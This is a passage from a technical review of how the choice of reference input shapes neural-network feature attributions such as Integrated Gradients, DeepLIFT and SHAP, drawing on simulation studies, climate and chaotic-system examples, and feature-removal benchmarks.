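Integrated Gradients reduces to the same formula. Shrinking the input towards zero shrinks every unit's input by the same factor, so no ReLU switches on or off along the line and the gradient stays constant. On such a network, 300 steps of Integrated Gradients give the same attributions as one gradient calculation. Exact Shapley values can differ. In the lower-of-two-ratings example, they were (½, ½), while the other methods gave (0, 1).

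With another reference, or with biases, gradient times input can differ greatly from DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients. The flat function from the start of the report has a bias. Its gradient at $x = 2$ is zero, so gradient times input is also zero, while DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients both give 1.

Ancona and colleagues also found that Rescale loses completeness in networks that multiply units together, including LSTMs. For example, $\max(0, x_1 - 1) \times \max(0, x_2)$ rises from 0 at a reference of zero to 1 at (2, 1). Their version of Rescale, which uses the ordinary gradient for the multiplication, gives each feature 1, so the attributions sum to 2. Integrated Gradients gives (¾, ¼), which sums to 1. Comparing the sum of the attributions with $f(x) - f(r)$ can therefore show that a network is unsuitable for DeepLIFT.

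### The limits of uniqueness

The uniqueness theorem applies only once $v$ is fixed. Lundberg and Lee's version includes this condition, holding "for a given simplified input mapping". Sundararajan and Najmi give each choice of $v$ its own name. Baseline Shapley uses a single reference, while Random Baseline Shapley averages over references drawn from a distribution $D$. KernelSHAP with a background sample estimates Random Baseline Shapley. In the two-layer network, Baseline Shapley gave (3/2, ½) with the reference (0, 0), and Random Baseline Shapley gave (¾, ¾). Each pair contains the unique Shapley values for its own value function.

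The fairness conditions behind the theorem also apply to $v$, not to the model. Suppose a lender gives one point for a steady job and one for a guarantor, and an applicant has both. The model treats the two features identically, but if 90% of the background cases have a job and 10% have a guarantor, the job gets 0.1 and the guarantor 0.9. Sundararajan and Najmi use an example with the same structure to show that features with equal roles in the model can get unequal attributions. The unequal shares aren't a mistake, since having a guarantor does more to set this applicant apart from the background, but a reader may expect equal shares from a theorem about fairness.

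Specifying each feature's distribution doesn't determine $D$. In the earlier example of $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1), averaging over the references (0, 0) and (1, 1) gave each feature ¼. If the user instead draws $x_1$ and $x_2$ independently, each is still 0 half the time, but (0, 1) and (1, 0) also occur as references, and each attribution rises to ⅜.

Sundararajan and Najmi show that Baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies a certain set of conditions on the model itself. One of these, demand monotonicity, requires that if raising a feature never lowers the output, raising it never lowers its attribution. The others are similar to the usual Shapley conditions. If proportionality replaces demand monotonicity, Integrated Gradients is the only method that qualifies. Proportionality requires that when a model depends only on the sum of the features and the reference is zero, the attributions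 are proportional to the features' values.

For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at (5, 1), with a reference of zero, the output is 216. Integrated Gradients splits it into 180 and 36, the same 5 to 1 ratio as the inputs, while Baseline Shapley splits it into 170 and 46. Someone who finds proportionality more natural has a reason to prefer Integrated Gradients. But both uniqueness results take the reference $r$ as given. Each identifies the same method whatever $r$ is, so they provide no grounds for choosing between a black image and a blurred one.

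The same paper compares the methods on a function that returns the lower of its two inputs, here 5 and 1. It lists the Baseline Shapley attributions as 2.5 and −1.5, which is an error, because the paper's own definition gives ½ to each input.

Sundararajan and Najmi also prove that the conditional value function can come as close as desired to Baseline Shapley's, given a suitable population. This happens, for example, when each feature independently takes its reference value in almost every case and the explained input's value in the rest. The present features then give no information about the absent ones, which are almost certainly at their reference values. So the gap between conditional attributions and single-reference ones comes from the population the user compares the input with, and no uniqueness theorem determines which population to use.

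### Shifting the data

Both of Sundararajan and Najmi's results require attributions to stay the same when a feature's units or zero point change, for example from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients meet this condition if the user also converts the reference. If the user leaves a reference of zero unconverted, it changes from 0 °C to 0 °F, or about −18 °C.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, turned this problem into a test. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLUs on MNIST digits, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and built a second network to compensate. If the shift is $m$ and a first-layer unit has weights $w$ and bias $b$, the new bias is

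$$b' = b - w \cdot m$$

Every unit then produces the same activation as before, so the two networks have identical predictions and gradients, and both are 98.3% accurate. Kindermans and colleagues argue that a reliable method should explain both networks the same way.

Gradient times input failed because the shifted pixel values enter the attribution directly. Integrated Gradients also failed with a reference of zero, but passed when the reference was a black image, defined as the lowest pixel value in the dataset and recalculated after the shift.

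They then added a picture of a checkered box, instead of a single number, to every image. The black reference now failed too, and the checkered pattern appeared in the explanations of the digits.

These results depend only on whether the reference shifts with the input. The shifted input is $x + m$, so its difference from the reference stays the same only if the new reference is $r + m$. Kindermans and colleagues didn't test DeepLIFT or the SHAP methods, but these methods also pass when the new reference is $r + m$, because the compensated network processes $x + m$ and $r + m$ exactly as the original processes $x$ and $r$.

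The rest of this table comes from applying the condition to the other common references, assuming the user recalculates each reference from the shifted data and repeats any random draws.

| Reference | Same number added to every pixel | Pattern added to every image |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Fails | Fails |
| Lowest value in the dataset, at every pixel | Passes | Fails |
| Blurred input | Passes | Fails, because blurring also smooths the pattern |
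| Feature mean | Passes | Passes |
| Background sample | Passes | Passes |
| Gaussian noise around the input | Passes | Passes |
| Most distant observation | Passes | Passes |

It is debatable whether a failure shows that the attribution method is unreliable. After the subtraction, black is −1 and white is 0, so a reference of zero now represents an all-white image instead of an all-black one. The attributions should then differ, because the input is being compared with a different image. The same applies to the checkered box, where a uniform reference for the shifted data corresponds to an image with a negative of the pattern in the original data. The test detects a reference that somebody has specified as a number without checking what the number represents.

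Passing isn't evidence of a good reference either, since a black image passes when the shift is uniform but still hides dark pixels.

Kindermans and colleagues propose normalising the data as a partial remedy. Subtracting each pixel's mean before training removes any constant shift, but subtracting one mean for all pixels removes only a shift that is the same for every pixel. Captum's default reference is still zero in 2026, so two teams with equivalent networks, one using pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0, would get different default explanations of the same digit.

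## Tests on simulated data and physical systems

A new reference only shifts the attributions of an additive model. But a network trained on additive data can learn interactions that the data don't contain, so it may not be exactly additive. Researchers can check how much this matters by generating data from a known formula, training a network on them, and comparing its attributions with the formula.

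### One formula, three references

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, begin with

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4 + \text{noise}$$

$X_1$ and $X_2$ are normally distributed with means of 0 and 2, respectively, and a standard deviation of 1. $X_3$ is uniformly distributed between −1 and 2, and $X_4$ is 1 in 40% of cases and 0 in the rest. A ReLU network was trained on 2,000 cases, and its predictions were explained for 1,000 others.

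The attributions to $X_2$ average about 2 with a reference of zero and about 0 with the feature means as the reference. The table shows the attributions an exact model would give for a single input, (1, 2, 1, 1).

| Feature | Value | Reference of zero | Feature means | Background sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| $X_3$ | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| $X_4$ | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
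| Sum | | 5 | 2.35 | 1.6 |

$X_2$ has the highest attribution under the zero reference and an attribution of 0 under the mean and the background sample. $X_3$ gets 0.75 under the mean and 0 under the background sample, because the square of its mean is 0.25 and the mean of its squares is 1. Koenen and Wright warn that someone could choose a reference to make a particular feature look important.

### Twelve additive effects

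Their main simulations use 12 independent features, each with its own effect:

$$Y = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{12} \beta_j\, g(X_j) + \text{noise}$$

The function $g$ is linear, is piecewise linear, or has jumps. For each feature, Koenen and Wright calculated the correlation between its attributions and its true effects, $\beta_j g(x_j)$, across 1,000 test inputs. They repeated each setting 200 times and averaged the results.

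Constant shifts don't affect this score, so an exact model would get a perfect 1 for $X_2$ under all three references in the example above. The score measures whether a method ranks inputs correctly on a given feature, and it can differ between references only if the network has learned something other than the formula.

With standardised features, whose mean is zero, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and expected gradients all correlated strongly with the true effects. With unscaled features, or features each divided by their largest absolute value, the methods with a reference of zero did worse, especially as the effects became less linear. Using the feature means as the reference fixed this. The same happened with categories coded as 0, 1, 2 and so on.

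A less accurate network can't explain the drop. The appendix reports the share of the outcome's variance that each network explained ($R^2$), and scaling made almost no difference to it:

| Type of effect | No scaling | Standardised | Divided by largest value | Linear regression, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Piecewise linear | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
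| With jumps | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.23 |

Koenen and Wright suggest that zero gives a poorer local approximation when it isn't at the centre of the data. This explanation fits gradient times input, which relies on the slope at a single point. Integrated Gradients doesn't rely on a single slope, and for an exactly additive network its correlation with the true effects would be the same under any reference. The drop in its correlation must therefore come mostly from interactions that the network learned by mistake, which affect the attributions more under some references than others. So the rule that a new reference only shifts the attributions holds less well for a trained network than for the formula that generated its data.

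In another simulation, four features had weak effects (0.1), four had medium effects (0.4) and four had strong effects (1). All the methods with a chosen reference or a background sample followed the strong effects closely. The methods with a background sample tended to be more accurate for the weak and medium effects.

### Finding the ten features that matter

Many users want to know which features a model relies on, rather than how each effect varies between inputs. Koenen and Wright tested this separately with 20 features, ten of which affected the outcome. For each test input, they ranked the features by the absolute size of their attributions and counted how many of the ten relevant features were in the top ten. Guessing would find half of them on average. They averaged the results over 1,000 test inputs and 500 repetitions, and varied the amount of training data.

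The methods that average over a background sample clearly beat those that use the mean as a single reference, although the two groups had been nearly equal in the correlation tests. DeepSHAP with the RevealCancel rule was the most reliable. Plain gradients, which had failed the correlation tests, were almost perfect for linear effects.

If the network ignored the ten irrelevant features, Integrated Gradients and exact Shapley values would give them zero under every reference, and the top ten would always be right. Errors occur when the network has learned a small false effect for an irrelevant feature and a relevant feature is close to its reference value. Such close values are common, because a normally distributed feature is within a tenth of a standard deviation of its mean in 8% of cases. On average, nearly one of the ten relevant features is that close. Gradients avoid the problem because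 the slope of a linear effect is the same everywhere.

Koenen and Wright suggest two reasons for the advantage of a background sample. A single reference may shift the attributions in a way that disrupts the ranking, or averaging over several references may give irrelevant features lower attributions. For a linear effect, the mean and the background sample give a relevant feature the same attribution, so only the second reason could apply there. That reason is plausible because false effects measured from many references would partly cancel out.

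### Do different references explain why methods disagree?

Koenen and Wright conclude that methods disagree mainly because they use different references. They also found some evidence for this in real data, using a network trained on COMPAS, a collection of US criminal defendants' records, to predict who would reoffend within two years. For most pairs of methods, the attributions to a given feature rose and fell together across defendants, but the methods ranked the features differently for the same defendant. Different references would produce this pattern in a nearly additive model.

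The simulations can't establish the conclusion more generally, because they contain no interactions or correlated features. Under these conditions, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values must agree if they use the same reference, so almost nothing but a difference in references could make them disagree. Koenen and Wright acknowledge both omissions.

In 2026, Wright and other researchers gave a different account. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, trace disagreement primarily to how methods handle interactions and how they handle dependence between features. The choice between a single reference, a background sample and conditional filling is part of the second cause, so the reference still matters in their account. One of their examples is

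$$f = 3X_1X_2 + X_3 + 2X_4$$

where $X_1$ averages 0 and $X_2$ is equally likely to be 1 or −1. Such an interaction would undermine the correlation test. If the reference has $X_1 = 0$, changing its value of $X_2$ from 1 to −1 produces new attributions to $X_1$ that have a correlation of zero with the old ones, under both Integrated Gradients and exact Shapley values.

Herbinger and colleagues propose splitting the data into regions where the methods agree. Among inputs with $X_2 = 1$, the effect of $X_1$ is $3X_1$, as long as the reference also comes from that region.

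### The same reference, different methods

Fixing the reference and seeing what disagreement remains tests Koenen and Wright's conclusion more directly. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) did this for Integrated Gradients and exact Shapley values with a single reference in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*.

Beyond additive models, they prove that the two methods agree on products of any number of different features, such as $x_1x_2x_3$. They differ on $x_1x_2^2$. Subtracting one of the paper's formulas from the other gives the gap for $x_1$:

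$$\phi_1^{\text{Shapley}} - \phi_1^{\text{IG}} = \tfrac16\,(x_1 - r_1)(x_2 - r_2)^2$$

The gap for $x_2$ is the same size with the opposite sign, because both methods' attributions must add up to the same total. The two gaps depend only on the input's distance from the reference, and doubling that distance in both features makes them eight times as large. For the input (2, 2) and the reference (0, 0), the Shapley values are (4, 4) and Integrated Gradients gives (2.67, 5.33). With the reference (1, 1), the Shapley values are (2.5, 4.5) and Integrated Gradients gives (2.33, 4.67), a difference that few users would consider a disagreement.

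Integrated Gradients and Shapley values also differ on $\max(x_1, x_2)$, which ReLU networks produce easily. With a reference of zero, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the larger feature, while Shapley values usually divide it when both features are positive. At (2, 1), Integrated Gradients gives (2, 0), while the Shapley values are (1.5, 0.5). The paper prints a different condition for Integrated Gradients, which credits $x_1$ whenever $x_1 + x_2$ is positive. This must be a mistake, because at (0.5, 0.9) the credits would sum to 1.4 when the output is 0.9. With the reference (1.5, 0.5), the methods agree at (2, 1) because $x_1$ is larger at every point they use.

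Feng and colleagues then trained ReLU networks on simulated data, with 10,000 cases and features that varied evenly between −1 and 2. They explained 100 inputs, using the midpoint, 0.5, as the reference for every feature. The first formula was additive, so any gap between the methods had to come from the network. They found gaps for all five features but considered them insubstantial. The second formula had interactions:

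$$x_1 + \dots + x_8 + x_1x_2 + 0.5\,x_3x_4^2 + 2\max(x_5, x_6) + 1.5\,|x_7 + x_8|$$

Here the methods disagreed even when explaining the formula itself, except on $x_1$ and $x_2$. The gaps between them were not much larger for the trained network than for the formula, so most of the disagreement came from interactions in the data and only a little from errors in what the network learned.

They judge the differences "not excessively big" overall, but the size depends on the interaction. With their reference and range of values, the $x_3x_4^2$ term can produce a gap of at most 0.28, and the term with the maximum a gap of up to 1.5. If $x_5$ is 2 and $x_6$ is 1.9, Integrated Gradients attributes 3 points from the latter term to $x_5$ and none to $x_6$, while the Shapley values are 1.6 and 1.4.

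The judgement also depends on the reference. No feature can be more than 1.5 from the midpoint. If the reference were instead at the lower end of the range, −1 for every feature, the largest possible gap would rise from 0.28 to 2.25 for $x_3x_4^2$ and from 1.5 to 3 for the maximum. Using the same reference for all methods removes one cause of disagreement between them, but the choice of reference affects how much disagreement remains.

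### One temperature map, four questions

*Carefully choose the baseline* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) applied Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP to a climate problem, using data from 80 simulations of the years 1850 to 2100 with one climate model. The simulations have the same greenhouse gases and other outside influences but differ in natural fluctuations, such as El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific.

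The network received a 10,512-pixel map of one year's temperatures from one simulation and had to predict that year's global temperature averaged over all 80 simulations. Averaging removes most of the natural fluctuations, so the network had to recognise the warming due to outside influences and ignore the natural fluctuations in the map. It had two small hidden layers, and its predictions were off by 0.068 °C on average in ten simulations it hadn't seen.

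They explained the prediction for one map of 2022, which was 15.4 °C, using four references:

| Reference map | Output there | Sum of attributions | Question | Regions that stood out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | About 0 °C | 15.4 °C | Why is the prediction 15.4 °C and not 0 °C? | Most areas between 55°S and 55°N, part of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | 1.3 °C | What made 2022 warmer than 1850–1880? | The Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, the Southern Ocean, the northern Pacific |
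| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | What made 2022 cooler than 2025? | The northern Pacific and the Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18 °C | −2.6 °C | What made 2022 cooler than the end of the century? | Most of the globe, especially the Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, the Southern Ocean and the northern Pacific |

The Himalayas are among the most important regions with the 1850–1880 reference but not with the zero reference. Much of the deep tropics stands out only with the zero reference. The two methods gave almost identical maps for each reference, which Mamalakis and colleagues attribute to the small network and nearly linear task. The choice of reference therefore mattered far more here than the choice between these methods.

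They interpret the map for the zero reference as a sign that the network has learned that heat in the tropics and subtropics keeps the planet above 0 °C, but the evidence for this is weak. In a nearly linear network, a pixel's attribution is roughly its weight times its difference from the reference. With a reference of 0 °C, places with a yearly average near freezing get almost no attribution, whatever their weight. If the researchers had recorded temperatures in kelvins and trained an equivalent network, a reference of zero would have meant −273 °C. A tropical sea at 27 °C would then be 300 degrees from the reference and a polar sea at −3 °C 270 degrees, so most of the contrast between them would disappear.

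Their reading of El Niño is more convincing. The tropical Pacific was much warmer in the 2025 map than in the 2022 one, but it got little attribution in that comparison. A small attribution despite a large difference means the network gives the region little weight, and Mamalakis and colleagues conclude that it has learned to treat El Niño as a natural fluctuation. The same reasoning applies to the high latitudes, which warmed strongly after 1850–1880 but contributed almost nothing. They could infer much less from a small attribution in a region where the two maps had similar temperatures.

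They recommend using several references only when a network predicts a quantity. For classification, they think a single uninformative reference should be enough, because the classes already define what the user is comparing. This seems too restrictive. Refusing a loan is also a classification, and its explanation depends on which group the lender compares the applicant with.

### A chaotic system with known equations

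In August 2026, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, repeated this kind of comparison on a system with known equations and strong interactions. The Lorenz-63 system is a simplified model of a fluid heated from below, with three variables:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10(y - x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(28 - z) - y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \tfrac83 z$$

Its path through the possible states has two lobes, like a butterfly's wings. The system circles in one lobe for a while and then crosses to the other. Near the centre, where the lobes meet, a tiny change in $x$ or $y$ can determine which lobe it circles in next.

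Higgs and colleagues trained a ReLU network to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead, which it did almost perfectly ($R^2$ = 0.9999). They measured a variable's importance at a given state by summing the absolute values of its attributions for the three predicted variables.

With the mean state as the reference, Integrated Gradients and SHAP gave similar results. The most important variable was $y$, largely because it influences the future value of $z$. Integrated Gradients gave all three variables little importance near the centre, and its attributions were roughly alike in the two lobes.

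They then ran Integrated Gradients with a state at the far edge of the left lobe as the reference. Importance fell almost to zero for states near that edge and increased towards the centre and the right lobe, which are further from the reference. The two lobes no longer had similar importance, although the system is symmetrical and the network hadn't changed.

For SHAP, they replaced the mean state with a background of real states close to the one being explained. $x$ and $y$ then gained importance around the centre, and the pattern resembled that of plain gradients. Completeness probably explains much of this. Neighbouring states stay together within a lobe, so the forecast there differs little from their average forecast, but it can differ a lot near the centre, where they separate.

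A scientist who used the mean state as the reference might conclude that the inputs matter least at the centre, while one who used nearby states would conclude that $x$ and $y$ matter most there. Both would be right for the reference they used, because the state near the centre is close to the average, but small changes to it have large consequences.

Higgs and colleagues changed the reference in a different way for each method, so their results don't show whether Integrated Gradients would respond to nearby states as SHAP did. They also note that SHAP's hybrid inputs will usually be states the system never reaches. They cite *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, by Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues, as early evidence from synthetic data that such inputs significantly distort attributions.

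### What counts as the true attribution

Because the equations are known, Higgs and colleagues could also calculate what the explanations should have been. They took the formulas for plain gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, and replaced the network's gradients with derivatives computed from the equations. They then compared the results with the network's explanations at 500 states.

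Each type of explanation matched its own physical version best. Apart from one outlying method, the correlation between attribution sizes was 0.86 to 0.99 for matching pairs and 0.19 to 0.33 for mismatched ones. The network's explanations were furthest from the physics inside the lobes, where its forecasts were best. Errors grow slowly there, so a network can forecast well without learning how each variable affects the next state.

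These comparisons can reveal a network that has learned the wrong relationships, or a method that calculates its attributions badly. They can't show which reference is right, because the physical version of Integrated Gradients needs a reference too. If the researchers had used the edge of the left lobe in both calculations, the equations would have given the true attributions for that reference as well.

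Additive simulations have the same limit, although it is easier to miss. *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (2021), an earlier benchmark from Mamalakis and colleagues, uses synthetic data for which the true attribution can be derived for every input. But even an additive formula fixes each feature's effect only up to a constant. For example, Koenen and Wright's formula contains the term $X_2$, which contributes 2 when $X_2 = 2$. Rewriting that term as $2 + (X_2 - 2)$ and treating the first 2 as part of the intercept would leave the predictions unchanged but make the contribution of $X_2$ 0.

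If Koenen and Wright had scored methods by distance from the true effects instead of by correlation, a reference of zero would have scored better under the first way of writing the formula, and the mean would have scored better under the second. Their data couldn't have shown which was better.

Sarpong and Commey argue that attributions should change with the reference. They consider this a failure only when researchers don't state their reference, or when they present attributions that depend on it as the definitive explanation.

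## Tests that remove the highest-ranked features

Most models have no known formula to check attributions against, so researchers often test attributions by removing features. If a method has ranked the right features highest, replacing their values should quickly change the model's output.

Removing the highest-ranked features can expose explanations that only look right. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Pascal Sturmfels, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee (2020) used a network trained on MNIST digits altered so that the brightness of the top left corner revealed the digit. An edge detector, which ignores the network, produced a sensible-looking explanation by outlining the digit. Attributions that used the training data as the reference highlighted the corner. Removing the corner from the test images confirmed that the network relied heavily on it.

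To remove a feature, however, the tester has to put another value in its place, and that value acts as a second reference.

### How the test works

A feature-removal test has four steps:

1. Compute the attributions for an input and rank the features from highest to lowest.
2. Replace the top feature, or the top few percent, with a masking value such as zero, the feature's mean or random noise.
3. Run the model on the altered input and record its output, or record its accuracy over many altered inputs.
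4. Mask the next features in the ranking and repeat.

Plotting the results gives a curve, and a good ranking makes it fall steeply at the start. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) describes the version for images, "pixel-flipping", and scores it by the area under the curve. If $x^{(k)}$ is the input after the tester has masked the top $k$ of its $d$ features, the score is essentially

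$$\text{Deletion} = \sum_{k=1}^{d} f\bigl(x^{(k)}\bigr)$$

and lower is better. An insertion test runs the other way. It starts with every feature masked and restores them from the highest-ranked down, so a higher score is better.

The lender's model, 5/3 × wages + 2/3 × savings, gives a score of 134 to the applicant with wages of 58 and savings of 56. With the reference (25, 50), the attributions are +55 for wages and +4 for savings. If the tester masks with the same values, masking wages first gives scores of 79 and then 75, which sum to 154. Masking savings first gives 130 and then 75, which sum to 205. The ranking passes because masking the higher-ranked feature first gives the lower sum.

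The test uses only the order of the features, so attributions of +5 and +4 would have scored the same, even though they would misstate how much the wages contributed.

Correct attributions don't always produce the best order either. Suppose a model gives 60 points for having both a steady job and a home, and 50 for savings. For an applicant with all three, compared with someone with none, the Shapley values are 50 for savings and 30 each for the job and the home. Masking the features in that order gives outputs of 60, 0 and 0. Masking the job first and then the savings gives 50, 0 and 0, which is a better score, because masking the job alone removes all 60 points. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) shows that ranking by Shapley value is optimal for additive models, and for increasing functions of them such as logistic regression, but not in general.

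### Six references on five tables

In 2021, Haug and colleagues used removal tests to compare references for all four methods on tabular data:

| Dataset | Cases | Features | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Activity Recognition | 10,299 | 561 | Which of six activities a person is doing, from sensors worn at the waist |
| Fraud Detection | 50,000 | 30 | Whether a card transaction is fraudulent |
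| Communities | 1,993 | 100 | Whether a US community has a high rate of violent crime |
| Spambase | 4,601 | 57 | Whether an email is spam |
| COMPAS | 7,214 | 11 | Whether a defendant will reoffend |

They trained on 80% of the cases and tested on the rest. For each method and reference, they masked the top K percent of features with random noise and measured how much the F1 score fell. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of actual positives that the model identifies).

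They also classified each reference as static (the same for every input) or dynamic, and as deterministic or stochastic (able to change between runs on the same input).

| Reference | Static or dynamic | Deterministic or stochastic | Result in the removal tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Static | Deterministic | Competitive |
| Expectation | Static | Stochastic | Competitive |
| Blurred input | Dynamic | Stochastic | Competitive |
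| Gaussian noise around the input | Dynamic | Stochastic | Competitive |
| Uniform noise | Dynamic | Stochastic | Often no better than random |
| Most distant observation | Dynamic | Deterministic | Often no better than random |
| Neutral point | Static | Deterministic | Not tested |

They left out the neutral point because it had no open-source implementation and existed only for certain types of network. No reference did best in every case. The taxonomy doesn't predict which references do well, since the blurred input and uniform noise have the same two labels but opposite results. It is more useful for record-keeping. A lender who uses a stochastic reference has to store the values drawn, or nobody can reproduce the explanation.

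Haug and colleagues suggest that attributions identify important features better when the reference follows the distribution of the data more closely. The experiment supports this only weakly, because three of the four competitive references were probably nearly identical.

They name zero as an example of a constant but don't specify which constant they used. If it was zero, it was also the mean of every continuous feature, because they had standardised these features. The background sample has about the same mean, so for a nearly linear model it would give almost the same attributions as a zero reference.

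The blurred reference would rank the features much as the constant reference does. Spreadsheet columns have no natural neighbours, so the researchers blurred each case under 1,000 random column orders and averaged the results. This pulls every value towards the row's average, which is usually near zero when the features are standardised. In a linear model, all the attributions then shrink by about the same proportion and keep their order. The two references did perform almost identically.

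The study is therefore better evidence for using an average case as the reference than for using zero. For example, it doesn't show that a reference of zero will work for a wages column that runs from 15 to 200.

Gaussian noise probably did well for a different reason. The noise is centred on the input, so in a linear model one draw $\varepsilon_i$ gives feature $i$ an attribution of $-w_i\varepsilon_i$. This depends on the feature's weight and the random draw, but not on the applicant's value for that feature. Ranking features by attribution size can still do well in a removal test, because replacing heavily weighted features with noise disrupts many predictions.

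The two weak references are sensitive to outliers. Suppose most applicants have wages between 20 and 60, but one has wages of 2,000. Uniform noise over the full range averages about 1,000, so wages will dominate nearly every explanation, even if the model gives them little weight. The most distant observation will usually be the applicant with wages of 2,000. Haug and colleagues similarly explain that these references may be outliers or lie outside the data.

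### What the tables can't settle

KernelSHAP explained a support vector machine, while the other three methods explained a neural network. If KernelSHAP's curve differs from the others, the cause could be the method or the model. This doesn't affect comparisons between references for a single method.

DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and Integrated Gradients were nearly the same method in this experiment. The network had a single hidden layer of ReLUs, followed by a sigmoid, which converts the final number into a probability. As explained earlier, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule and Integrated Gradients agree on a single layer of ReLUs under every reference. Rescale then handles the sigmoid by multiplying all the attributions by the same factor, which doesn't change their order. DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT's results over a sample. The finding that all four methods were sensitive to the reference therefore comes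 from something closer to two independent tests than four.

Haug and colleagues chose a shallow network because deeper ones tend to dampen noise in their inputs, which would have hidden the effect of masking. That choice was reasonable for the test, but it removed most of the differences between the methods.

KernelSHAP also did worse on datasets with many features, whichever reference it used. The effect was visible on Communities and larger on Human Activity Recognition, where limited hardware restricted the KernelSHAP test to 400 cases. With 561 features, there are 2^561 possible masks, and the researchers couldn't increase the number they sampled to match. These results reflect too few sampled masks more than a poor choice of reference.

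On Fraud Detection, all the references performed equally well. But only 0.2% of the transactions were in the smaller class, so a test set of 10,000 would contain about 20 from that class. Haug and colleagues advise caution here, and note that removal tests in general don't account for interactions between features.

### Why uniform noise did better on images

Sturmfels and colleagues ran a similar comparison in 2020 on photographs, using the deep network Inception V4. They applied Integrated Gradients, or its average over many references, to 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images. The references included a blurred copy of the input, uniform noise, Gaussian noise, the image most distant from the input and a sample of training images.

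The first test masked the highest-ranked pixels and tracked the network's output for the correct class. One version masked them with the mean and another with a blurred copy of the image. Training images and uniform noise did better than most of the other references. The blurred reference did as well as these two when the test also masked by blurring.

Neighbouring pixels reveal much of what a masked pixel contained, so a second test removed a whole box around the centre of the attributions. All the references did about equally well in this test, and only slightly better than random noise. Random noise also puts the box near the middle of the image, where the subject of a photograph usually is.

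Uniform noise was among the best references for photographs but among the worst for tables. Haug and colleagues suggest that a uniform distribution may be too simple to describe varied tabular data. But it also describes photographs poorly, so a poor match to the data can't fully explain the difference.

The range of the features probably matters more. Every pixel has the same limited range, and photographs use most of it, so uniform noise averages to a mid-grey fairly close to the average pixel. In a table with outliers, uniform noise can average far from any typical case. Uniform noise would then do well on photographs in a test that masks with the mean. The two experiments also used different masking values, models and measures of damage, any of which could have contributed.

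Sturmfels and colleagues asked whether uniform-noise references would do even better if the test masked pixels with uniform noise, and whether training-image references would do better if the test replaced pixels with those of another image. They left both experiments to future work.

### A test that favours its own reference

For a linear model, the answer follows from a short calculation. If the tester masks feature $i$ with the value $m_i$, the output falls by

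$$c_i = w_i(x_i - m_i)$$

This is exactly the attribution that all four methods give when the reference is $m$. A feature masked at step $k$ stays masked for the remaining $d - k + 1$ steps, so if $u_k$ is the feature in position $k$ of the ranking,

$$\text{Deletion} = d\,f(x) - \sum_{k=1}^{d}(d-k+1)\,c_{u_k}$$

The features masked first count the most, so the score is lowest when the tester masks features in descending order of $c_i$. No other reference can give a lower score than the one that matches the masking value.

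The lender's applicant shows the effect. The reference (25, 50) ranks wages first and the reference (55, 20) ranks savings first. These are the model's outputs after the test masks the top feature:

| Reference used for the attributions | Test masks with (25, 50) | Test masks with (55, 20) |
|---|---|---|
| (25, 50), wages first | 79 | 129 |
| (55, 20), savings first | 130 | 110 |

In each test, the attributions whose reference matches the masking value score better. A tester who used only one masking value would conclude that one reference was better, even though both sets of attributions are correct.

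In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove that gradient times input, Integrated Gradients with a reference of zero, and two methods that hide parts of the input give the best possible rankings for linear models when the test replaces the removed features with zeros.

They also consider a test that adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each masked feature, and conclude that ranking the features by their gradients is then optimal, but this order is backwards. The noise adds ½ on average, so masking a feature with a large positive weight raises the output. Starting with the highest weight therefore gives the worst deletion score, and the best order starts with the lowest. Since the best order still depends only on the weights and not on the input's values, they are right that changing how the test masks features changes which ranking is best.

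Interactions make the advantage less certain, as the example with the job, home and savings showed, but they don't remove the dependence on the masking value. Hama and colleagues call the choice of reference in these tests "crucial" and describe how two tests could disagree about one image. An attacker can sometimes change an image's classification by altering only a few pixels. The classification appears to depend on a few pixels if the test masks with pixels from the altered image, but it may appear to depend on many if the test uses a blurred image. Hama and colleagues consider both answers correct because the questions differ.

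A removal test is therefore poorly suited to choosing a reference. It is more useful for comparing two methods that share a reference, as long as the test also uses that reference to mask features.

Even this comparison isn't neutral between methods. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) describes feature removal as the basis of both Shapley explanations and the tests that score them. KernelSHAP computes its attributions from copies of the input with some features replaced by reference values, and a removal test evaluates them on the same kind of copies. Integrated Gradients uses points between the input and the reference, and the test doesn't evaluate the model at those points.

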